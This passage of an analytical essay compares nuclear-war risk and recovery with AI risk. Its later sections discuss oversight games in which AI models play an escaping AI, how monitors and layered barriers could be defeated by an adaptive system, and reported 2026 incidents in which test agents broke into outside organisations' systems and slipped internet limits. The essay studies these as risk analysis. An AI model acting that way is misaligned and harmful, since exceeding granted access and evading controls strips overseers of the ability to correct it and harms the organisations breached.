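What survivors inherited would be less useful if they could no longer operate it. A tractor needs fuel, tyres and spare parts, which in turn depend on other supplies, often from other continents, such as natural rubber, which grows only in the tropics. Some of the academics Rodriguez consulted thought this dependence could cause civilisation to collapse even if half of humanity survived and no buildings or machines were damaged. One expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working.

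The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle offered a general explanation of this kind of weakness in *Complexity and Robustness* (2002). They called a system "robust yet fragile" if design or evolution had made it good at handling familiar shocks and, in the process, badly exposed to unfamiliar ones. One of their models was a forest with firebreaks.

In a simplified version, a forester has a row of 100 plots and can afford nine firebreaks. Even spacing gives ten blocks of 10 plots, so any fire burns 10 plots. But suppose 98 per cent of fires start in the first 45 plots. The forester can do better by dividing those into nine blocks of 5 and leaving the other 55 plots as one large block. The average loss per fire is then

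0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 55 = 6 plots

This is clearly better than 10, and the forest will look very safe for years. But the worst fire now burns 55 plots. If the weather changed and lightning struck all 100 plots equally often, the average loss would rise to 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 55, or 32.5 plots, more than three times the loss in the evenly divided forest.

Carmakers discovered a similar weakness in March 2011, when an earthquake stopped a factory in Hitachinaka, Japan, that made a large share of the world's control chips for cars. Toyota bought parts from many suppliers, which protected it if one failed, but a number of those suppliers relied on the same chips. Production fell in several countries. Toyota then had its suppliers keep months of chips in stock, which helped it for a while during the worldwide shortage that began in the pandemic.

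The factory reopened within three months, partly because carmakers and other companies sent their own people to repair it. They could do so because most of Japan still had electricity, transport and engineers to spare. After a nuclear war, many factories would stop at the same time, and the people who might have repaired them would be dealing with disasters of their own.

Vasco Grilo, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, thinks a global collapse is very unlikely even so. He cites an estimate that no country could destroy more than about 65,000 square kilometres in a first strike, equal to 3.4 per cent of the world's urban area. But area is a poor measure of damage to a network, because a site as small as the Hitachinaka factory can matter to the whole network. Grilo himself mentions research on chokepoints in the food trade, the ports and straits through which an unusually large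 share of the world's grain passes.

Rodriguez gives a better answer to the worry about supply networks. She finds it hard to believe that 4 billion people would fail to keep essential systems running anywhere, and most of the experts she asked agreed that the systems might fail in some regions but not in all at once. A recovering society also wouldn't need today's networks. Several European countries kept vehicles running on gas from burning wood during the world wars, and in the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Fragile supply networks are therefore a strong reason to expect more places to collapse, but a weaker reason to expect the collapse to be permanent.

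### Coal and repeated shocks

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. A Happier World reports MacAskill's concern that if 99 per cent of people died, the 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without that coal. This is one of his reasons for wanting to close coal plants soon.

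Rodriguez thinks that enough coal remains for at least one recovery. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, the largest in the world, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain did in 1850. It is a surface mine, so it needs no deep shafts. But it relies on giant excavators and long railways, so early miners would get much less out of it. A recovering society could also use charcoal from managed forests and power from wind and water, but these would favour places with plenty of trees or rivers.

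Rodriguez is much less sure that humanity could rebuild after many collapses. Each recovery would use up more of what the next one would need. Repeated collapses are a concern because a society that had regained industry could also regain nuclear weapons, and might fight another war.

Shocks could also coincide. A nuclear war might come during a pandemic, or in a world already much hotter. Rodriguez's first paper covers some combinations, such as nuclear winter with biological weapons, but excludes a second catastrophe that strikes after the collapse. A small population might survive either a failed harvest or an epidemic, but not both in the same year.

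Rodriguez has become somewhat more pessimistic since writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. Her argument that farming would return quickly assumes a suitable climate. If warming became extreme, farming could be much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years, longer than any plausible recovery would take. A nuclear winter would end within years.

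### What kind of society would return

A recovered civilisation might be worse than the present one. Haydn Belfield summarised his chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) in a comment on A Happier World's video. He thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He considers it more important which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. MacAskill, in an interview that Grilo quotes, likewise found it plausible that the recovered civilisation's values would matter more in the very long run than the chance of extinction.

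In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that many ordinary people were better off after their state fell, and that people in the former Roman lands grew taller and healthier. He calls such states Goliaths. According to *Metacrisis Salon #9*, a page about one of his talks, he thinks three conditions allowed them to grow: resources that rulers can loot, weapons that a few people can monopolise, and land that their subjects cannot easily leave.

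Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be a relief. Most people under Rome could farm without the empire, but most people today do specialised work and depend on global infrastructure. Modern rulers also have nuclear weapons. If Kemp is right about what produces Goliaths, survivors who went back to growing grain might also end up living under harsh, unequal states again.

Such a decline might not be permanent. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, three of the countries best placed to feed themselves through a nuclear winter, are democracies with strong institutions, although hunger and large numbers of refugees would severely strain those institutions. A tyranny would also have to cover the whole world for a very long time to destroy humanity's potential. Rodriguez similarly doubts that survivors would reject technology for good, because enforcing any rule on every group on Earth would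 probably take advanced weapons and surveillance, which a shattered world would not have. The worry is stronger for a world that had recovered enough to build them again.

### How likely nuclear war is to be an existential catastrophe

Published estimates of the worst outcomes of nuclear war differ by a factor of millions. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave about a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He said each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) objects that even this range looks too narrow for such an uncertain subject.

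Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, estimated the chance that nuclear war would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Grilo compares their median estimates with his own calculation, which covers only extinction, for a typical year between 2025 and 2050.

| Estimate | Outcome | As stated | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Extinction, or a permanent collapse or tyranny | 1 in 1,000 in a century | 1 in 100,000 |
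| Tournament, 88 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.074% by 2100 | About 1 in 105,000 |
| Tournament, 13 nuclear experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.55% by 2100 | About 1 in 14,000 |
| Grilo | Extinction | 6 in a trillion a year | About 1 in 170 billion |

Grilo's calculation follows the formula p = c × g × e. He took the yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war as 1.31 per cent, based on a public forecasting site. He then simulated how many weapons would explode, how many would hit cities and how much soot they would produce, and found a 4.22 per cent chance that such a war would leave the world unable to grow enough food for everyone. He put the chance of extinction in that case at 1 in a million. Multiplying the three gives about 1 in 2 billion a year.

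He then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this estimate and a second one, about 6 in 100 trillion a year, which was based on how deaths in past wars were distributed. This lowered his result by a further factor of about 90.

The 1 in a million figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Grilo derives it from the yearly extinction risk of a typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years. But that risk is an average over mostly ordinary years, and he needs the risk in a world that cannot feed itself. He also cites the climate scientist Luke Oman, who guessed a risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Grilo argues that the risk would be lower with less soot. If we use Oman's higher figure and leave out the record of past wars, the result is about 1 in 18 million a year, roughly 9,000 times Grilo's answer but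 still far below the tournament's medians.

Past wars are also doubtful evidence about a kind of war that nobody has fought. Grilo replies that his figures already reflect some indirect effects, because they include soldiers who died of disease and hunger, but none of those wars darkened the sky over every continent.

The possibility of argument error matters here too. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Grilo's model was badly wrong, and the yearly risk in that case was 1 in a million, the total risk would be about 1 in a billion, roughly 170 times his figure. He accepts that readers should be sceptical of such tiny numbers, but says that unknown factors might equally mean he has overestimated the risk. However, an overestimate matters less than an underestimate, because the true risk can be at most 6 in a trillion below his figure but could be far more than that above it.

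He makes a fair criticism of the tournament in return. People tend to choose probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent for steps they do not understand, and multiplying a few such guesses cannot produce a very small number. Some participants thought nuclear war was almost certain to leave at least 5,000 people alive, since about that many spend the summer in Antarctica alone. The superforecasters also put the yearly risk up to 2100 at more than seven times the yearly risk up to 2030, although those who forecast the number of warheads in 2040 expected little change.

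Ord's figure is harder to compare with Grilo's, because it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If we keep Grilo's chances of nuclear use and of a food shortage, Ord's 1 in 100,000 a year would require about a 1.8 per cent chance that a war which left the world short of food ended in existential catastrophe. Rodriguez's estimates imply a 0.01 to 3 per cent chance that civilisation would not recover from a collapse. Ord's estimate is therefore plausible if a war that caused a food shortage would usually bring down civilisation and Rodriguez's more pessimistic figures are right. If her most optimistic figure is right, Ord's estimate is more than a hundred times too high.

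## Whether the cases support concern about AI

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI systems with goals that conflict with human goals will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. No AI system has yet done anything like the damage of a nuclear weapon, so people who worry about AI often turn to nuclear history for evidence. They argue that institutions that left so little room for error with nuclear weapons will leave as little with AI. This is the fifth premise of the argument from near-misses, and it depends on how similar the two technologies are.

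### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

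Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" but tested the bomb anyway. He feared that an arms race with China would lead people to take similarly excessive risks with AI. His remarks are among the signatories' public comments that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

Zhao has the history partly wrong. Teller worried mainly about nitrogen, not oxygen. More importantly, the theorists who had worked on the problem did not think in July 1945 that the test might destroy the world. Trinity is therefore a poor example of scientists knowingly risking everyone's lives.

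Other parts of nuclear history support Zhao's point about competition more strongly. Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, so for most of the war the Americans were racing a rival that had hardly started. They tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered, though the war with Japan continued. Later, the US Air Force preferred new weapons to safety improvements.

Ord was more cautious about the comparison in 2022. He noted that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI is not itself a weapon, so he hoped its developers would not race in the same way. Four years later, several signatories described such a race. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI systems build better AI systems to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. This comparison illustrates his fear but is not evidence for it. By April 1939 physicists had evidence that a chain reaction was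 possible because they had measured how many neutrons uranium released when it split, whereas AI researchers have no agreed measure of the equivalent quantity for AI.

A race can also make mistakes more likely even when everyone in it is careful. Ord describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several groups can act alone, so the most optimistic group decides for all. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If any of them can release it alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). If they decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would be less than 1 per cent.

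In March 1939 Fermi wanted to publish results about the chain reaction, but Szilard and Teller voted against it, and he agreed to go along with the majority. This episode is a stronger argument for building ways to coordinate AI development than Zhao's account of Trinity.

### Tegmark's call for a calculation

Unlike Zhao, who treats Trinity as a warning, the physicist Max Tegmark treats it as an example to follow. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI, one that surpasses people in all respects. He said it was not enough for them to say "we feel good about it". He had himself calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

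*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability that such a system escapes human control the "Compton constant". The name comes from a doubtful story, which the paper itself calls apocryphal, and accounts of Compton's limit differ. Pearl Buck gave it as about three in a million, the Guardian gives one in three million, and the paper gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times the Guardian's figure.

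To start estimating the chance of losing control of AI, Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which a guard tried to catch or contain an opponent: a party game about finding a hidden killer, a debate before a judge, a search for flaws hidden in computer code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its makers. They compared the models' general ability using Elo, a rating system from chess. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten times as often as it loses.

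They then calculated how well people could control a strong model through a chain of weaker ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. For a gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in the debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game, 10 per cent in the search for flaws and 9.4 per cent in the escape role-play. Even the debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. The two lowest results imply a failure rate of about 90 per cent, close to Tegmark's figure.

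Unlike LA-602, the report on igniting the atmosphere, these results do not set an upper limit on the danger. They could be wrong in either direction, like the yield predicted for Castle Bravo. A real system might be much better at escaping than a model playing a part, or it might never try. In the role-play, another AI model decided whether the escape had succeeded. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that they instructed the models to deceive rather than training them to.

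People can also change the chance of losing control of an AI system, because it depends on what the system can do, what it has access to and who is watching it. They could not change whether an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air, because physics determined that.

Companies may also face the risk repeatedly. If each attempt to control a new system has a probability p of failing permanently, and attempts come at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is

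(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of losing control and there is one attempt a month, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 69 months, or just under six years. With one attempt a year, it would take about 69 years. Slower development would therefore reduce the risk over a decade even if no single attempt became safer, provided companies did not make each step correspondingly larger.

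Companies do not yet have a calculation that could replace these rough estimates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposed structure for arguing that a company could safely deploy a powerful AI that might be working against it, but nobody has demonstrated such an argument for a real system. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google gives one reason in his comment on the letter. He says researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters".

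Anyone attempting the calculation would also have to decide what counts as a cautious assumption. Ord writes that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume one would happen and take precautions. The same confusion arose at a conference on AI safety in 2015. AI researchers thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety researchers thought it conservative to assume that it would be faster. LA-602 was conservative in Szilard's sense, and a useful calculation for AI would have to be too.

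The lack of a calculation does not show that AI is dangerous, but it means people have to rely on judgement. Engels and colleagues report expert estimates that range from negligible to so high that losing control is the default outcome. They attribute a 2023 estimate of 10 to 20 per cent to Amodei. Even 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times the risk at which Compton would reportedly have stopped.

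Someone who believes that figure and continues accepts a risk that Compton said he would refuse. They could reply that less careful companies would go ahead anyway, as the Manhattan Project's scientists feared Germany would. That reply may be right, but it also supports Zhao's claim that competition makes people accept greater risks.

### Barriers against something that can act

In 1983, three command centres, separate radars and a rule of waiting for nuclear explosions stood between Petrov's report and a launch. AI developers also use several barriers. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), they can restrict a system's access to files, code, the internet and other tools, or require a person to approve certain actions. They can also use other AI systems to monitor it.

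How much the barriers help depends partly on how they are arranged. Any one of the centres above Petrov could have stopped the alarm, but in the chain of guards that Engels and colleagues studied, every guard has to succeed. If three guards each fail independently 1 time in 10, the chain fails about 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), whereas three independent backups with the same failure rate would all fail 1 time in 1,000. A longer chain can still help, because each guard then faces an opponent only slightly stronger than itself.

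The barriers may also share weaknesses. If a company uses one AI model to monitor another, and both learned from much of the same data, they may have the same blind spots. A restriction on internet access would not have them, just as radar was unaffected by sunlight on clouds over Montana.

The bigger difference from 1983, when sunlight caused the false alarm, is that an AI system could try to get past the barriers meant to stop it. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI systems now "have goals on their own" that they can actively pursue. Barriers that rarely fail against a random fault can fail much more often against a system that keeps trying. A single fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all the barriers is unlikely to do harm, but a system that made 1,000 independent attempts, with the same odds each time, would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

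Greater ability also helps the guards. In three of Engels and colleagues' four games, the guards' skill rose faster with general ability than their opponents' did. The exception was the search for flaws in code, where more able models gained more as attackers than as guards. A company with a strong and trustworthy guard might therefore keep up, but its strongest system is often its newest, which it has had the least time to learn to trust.

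Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned AI, worries that competition will make "margins for error" increasingly small. His concern is reasonable, because each new system can find weaknesses that its predecessor could not, even if the barriers have not changed. A nuclear early-warning system could also become less safe over time, but its false alarms could not adapt in response to earlier ones.

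### Whether errors can be undone

People have so far been able to reverse many errors with AI, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A company can stop a training run, disconnect a system from the internet or withdraw a product. Axios reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model, returned in a limited capacity once it had safeguards.

Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, objects in comments saved by akrolsmir that AI has no off switch "you can just flip". He is right about AI as a whole, because companies in several countries run it. Nor can anyone reliably recall a model once other people have copied its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). But his objection is weaker for a single system that runs only on its maker's computers.

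Engels and colleagues warn that people may have only one chance to control the first superhuman systems. This would be true if an escaped system could prevent anyone from correcting the mistake, and AI would then resemble nuclear war. If people could still find and shut down parts of the system, AI would be more like an epidemic, which gives them repeated chances to intervene. Which comparison is right depends on abilities that no known system has shown, so past recoveries cannot settle the question.

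### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

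Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Whether these were near-misses depends on the catastrophe. The agents did gain unauthorised access to real systems, but they were much further from causing a catastrophe for civilisation. To do that, they would have had to keep operating after people discovered them and do enormous damage despite efforts to stop them. Nobody has published evidence that they were close to doing so. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The Goldsboro accident, similarly, came much closer to an explosion than to a war.

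Politicians have mostly treated the incidents as a warning. State lawmakers called them "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), US congressman Gottheimer cited them as a reason for mandatory rules.

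The timing gives this reading some support. The victim disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the company's monitoring had failed to catch it in time. The earliest Anthropic incident happened about three months before the public heard of it. In 2007 the US Air Force likewise took a day and a half to notice that six nuclear-armed missiles were missing from their base.

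The incidents can also be read as showing that safeguards worked, at least in part. Companies test AI systems partly to discover dangerous abilities before the public can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents once they understood what had happened, and OpenAI's agents did not remain at large. Gottheimer describes the models as escaping secure environments, but Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. If staff left an opening by mistake, the breach is better evidence that companies sometimes fail to build good barriers than that models can defeat them. Normal accidents usually start with small mistakes of this kind.

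People who already trusted AI companies and people who already distrusted them may both think these events confirm their views, as Plous's participants did with his accounts of technological breakdowns. It would be better to ask which barriers remained when the agents were most successful, and how often each barrier would hold against a more capable system.

### Whether the incidents led to repairs

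The companies responded faster than nuclear forces often did. The United States, for example, kept flying bombers armed with hydrogen bombs for seven years after Goldsboro. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a delay to the company's largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

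These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents, when agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the company had to deal with a new problem soon after addressing the last one, as NORAD did in 1980.

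OpenAI reported the September incident within days, which may be a sign of better monitoring, but such caution may not last under competition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, who accuses technology companies of calling for safety in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. In early September the United States still had no mandatory national framework for AI companies.

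Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, offers a more hopeful comparison in his comment on the letter. Governments agreed by treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer before the worst damage occurred. This was easier in one respect than slowing AI research, because manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals. A company that slows its AI research has no obvious substitute to sell. But the ozone treaty shows that countries can act together on scientific evidence of a danger, without waiting for a near-miss.

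### A vulnerable world or a normal technology

Even a perfect record with nuclear weapons might be weak evidence about AI if humanity survived because physics happens to make such weapons very hard to build. Ord estimates that at its peak the Manhattan Project employed a thousandth of the American population, and that separating the two forms of uranium took about 60 per cent of its budget. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe argue in Aeon that this difficulty was lucky. If anyone could have made such a weapon from glass, metal and an electric current, no command procedure would have kept it from the few people who wanted to use it.

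Bostrom put forward a general version of this idea, the vulnerable world hypothesis, in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom used Teller's fear about the atmosphere to illustrate how an invention with a hidden danger might accidentally destroy its makers.

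The hypothesis explains why good safeguards in the past might not be enough, but it does not show that the urn contains a black ball or that AI is one. The technologies that people have survived are some evidence against the hypothesis. If historians identified 50 comparably powerful technologies, none of which had led to devastation, the uniform prior would give a 1 in 52 chance that the next one would.

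The anthropic shadow does little to weaken this evidence, because devastation in Bostrom's sense would leave plenty of survivors to record it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the next technology will resemble the previous 50. AI might differ from them because it can act, or because it speeds up the invention of other technologies. Bostrom's remedies are also dangerous, since a government powerful enough to watch everyone could become a lasting tyranny.

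The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposite case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions would therefore have time to adapt, and familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access could keep people in control.

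Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want resilience, by which they mean preparing in advance both to limit damage and to recover from it. They oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because a society that relied on this restriction could be badly exposed if it failed. Their argument is similar to Carlson and Doyle's warning about "robust yet fragile" systems.

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. The known victims were a few organisations, and people contained the agents by ordinary methods. But the slow spread of AI through the economy offered no protection, because the failures happened during companies' own tests and training, before hospitals or power stations had to decide whether to use the systems. In a comment on the letter, Alex Cloud of Anthropic says that a year earlier he wrote his own code, but that he now gives high-level instructions to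 Claude, the company's AI model. His experience is a poor guide to other industries, because AI companies are probably among the quickest to adopt their own products, but it does suggest that the most dangerous work may also be changing fastest.

Resilience is a sound aim against harms that people can survive and learn from. It is less dependable against an AI system that could interfere with the recovery, which an earthquake or a false alarm cannot do. How much to rely on resilience depends on whether such a system is possible and how soon it might exist, and there is not enough evidence in nuclear history or in AI incidents so far to determine either.

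### AI in nuclear command

AI could also affect the risk of nuclear war. Petrov's story is a natural argument for keeping people in charge, because he doubted the alarm for reasons that were not part of the computer's program.

The argument for human control is sound, but one person at a console is not enough. Podvig's analysis suggests that several other people would also have had to mistake the false alarm for a real attack before a launch. Petrov could disagree with the warning system because he knew how it worked and had a few minutes to think. A person who must approve a computer's recommendation in 30 seconds, with no other source of information, adds much less protection. People can also create the danger, as the captain of the submarine B-59 may have done.

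In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was politically important, but it was not a treaty and had no means of verifying compliance. It also covered only the decision to use the weapons, whereas the error in the 1983 Petrov incident was a false warning of attack. A government could keep its promise while relying on AI to determine whether an attack was under way.

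Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven language models for advice on 400 expert-written scenarios, covering matters such as escalation and military intervention. Some models recommended markedly more escalation than others, and the models' advice also varied with the country involved. A government's choice of model could therefore affect the advice its leaders receive.

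In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, had three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn they announced their intentions and chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in, even when losing.

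These results are a good reason not to give such models control over weapons, but they are weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. The models faced no consequences, and they may have treated the exercise as a game or a story in which nuclear weapons were meant to be used. Payne's scenarios began with serious confrontations, whereas officers mostly deal with ambiguous warnings in calm periods. The studies are also little help in judging whether an AI system would have recognised the 1983 alarm as false.

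AI might help with that task if it compared information from separate sensors and reported any reasons for uncertainty to people who had time to examine them. A system that only analysed the satellite's signal would help as little as the Soviet computer checks did in 1983.
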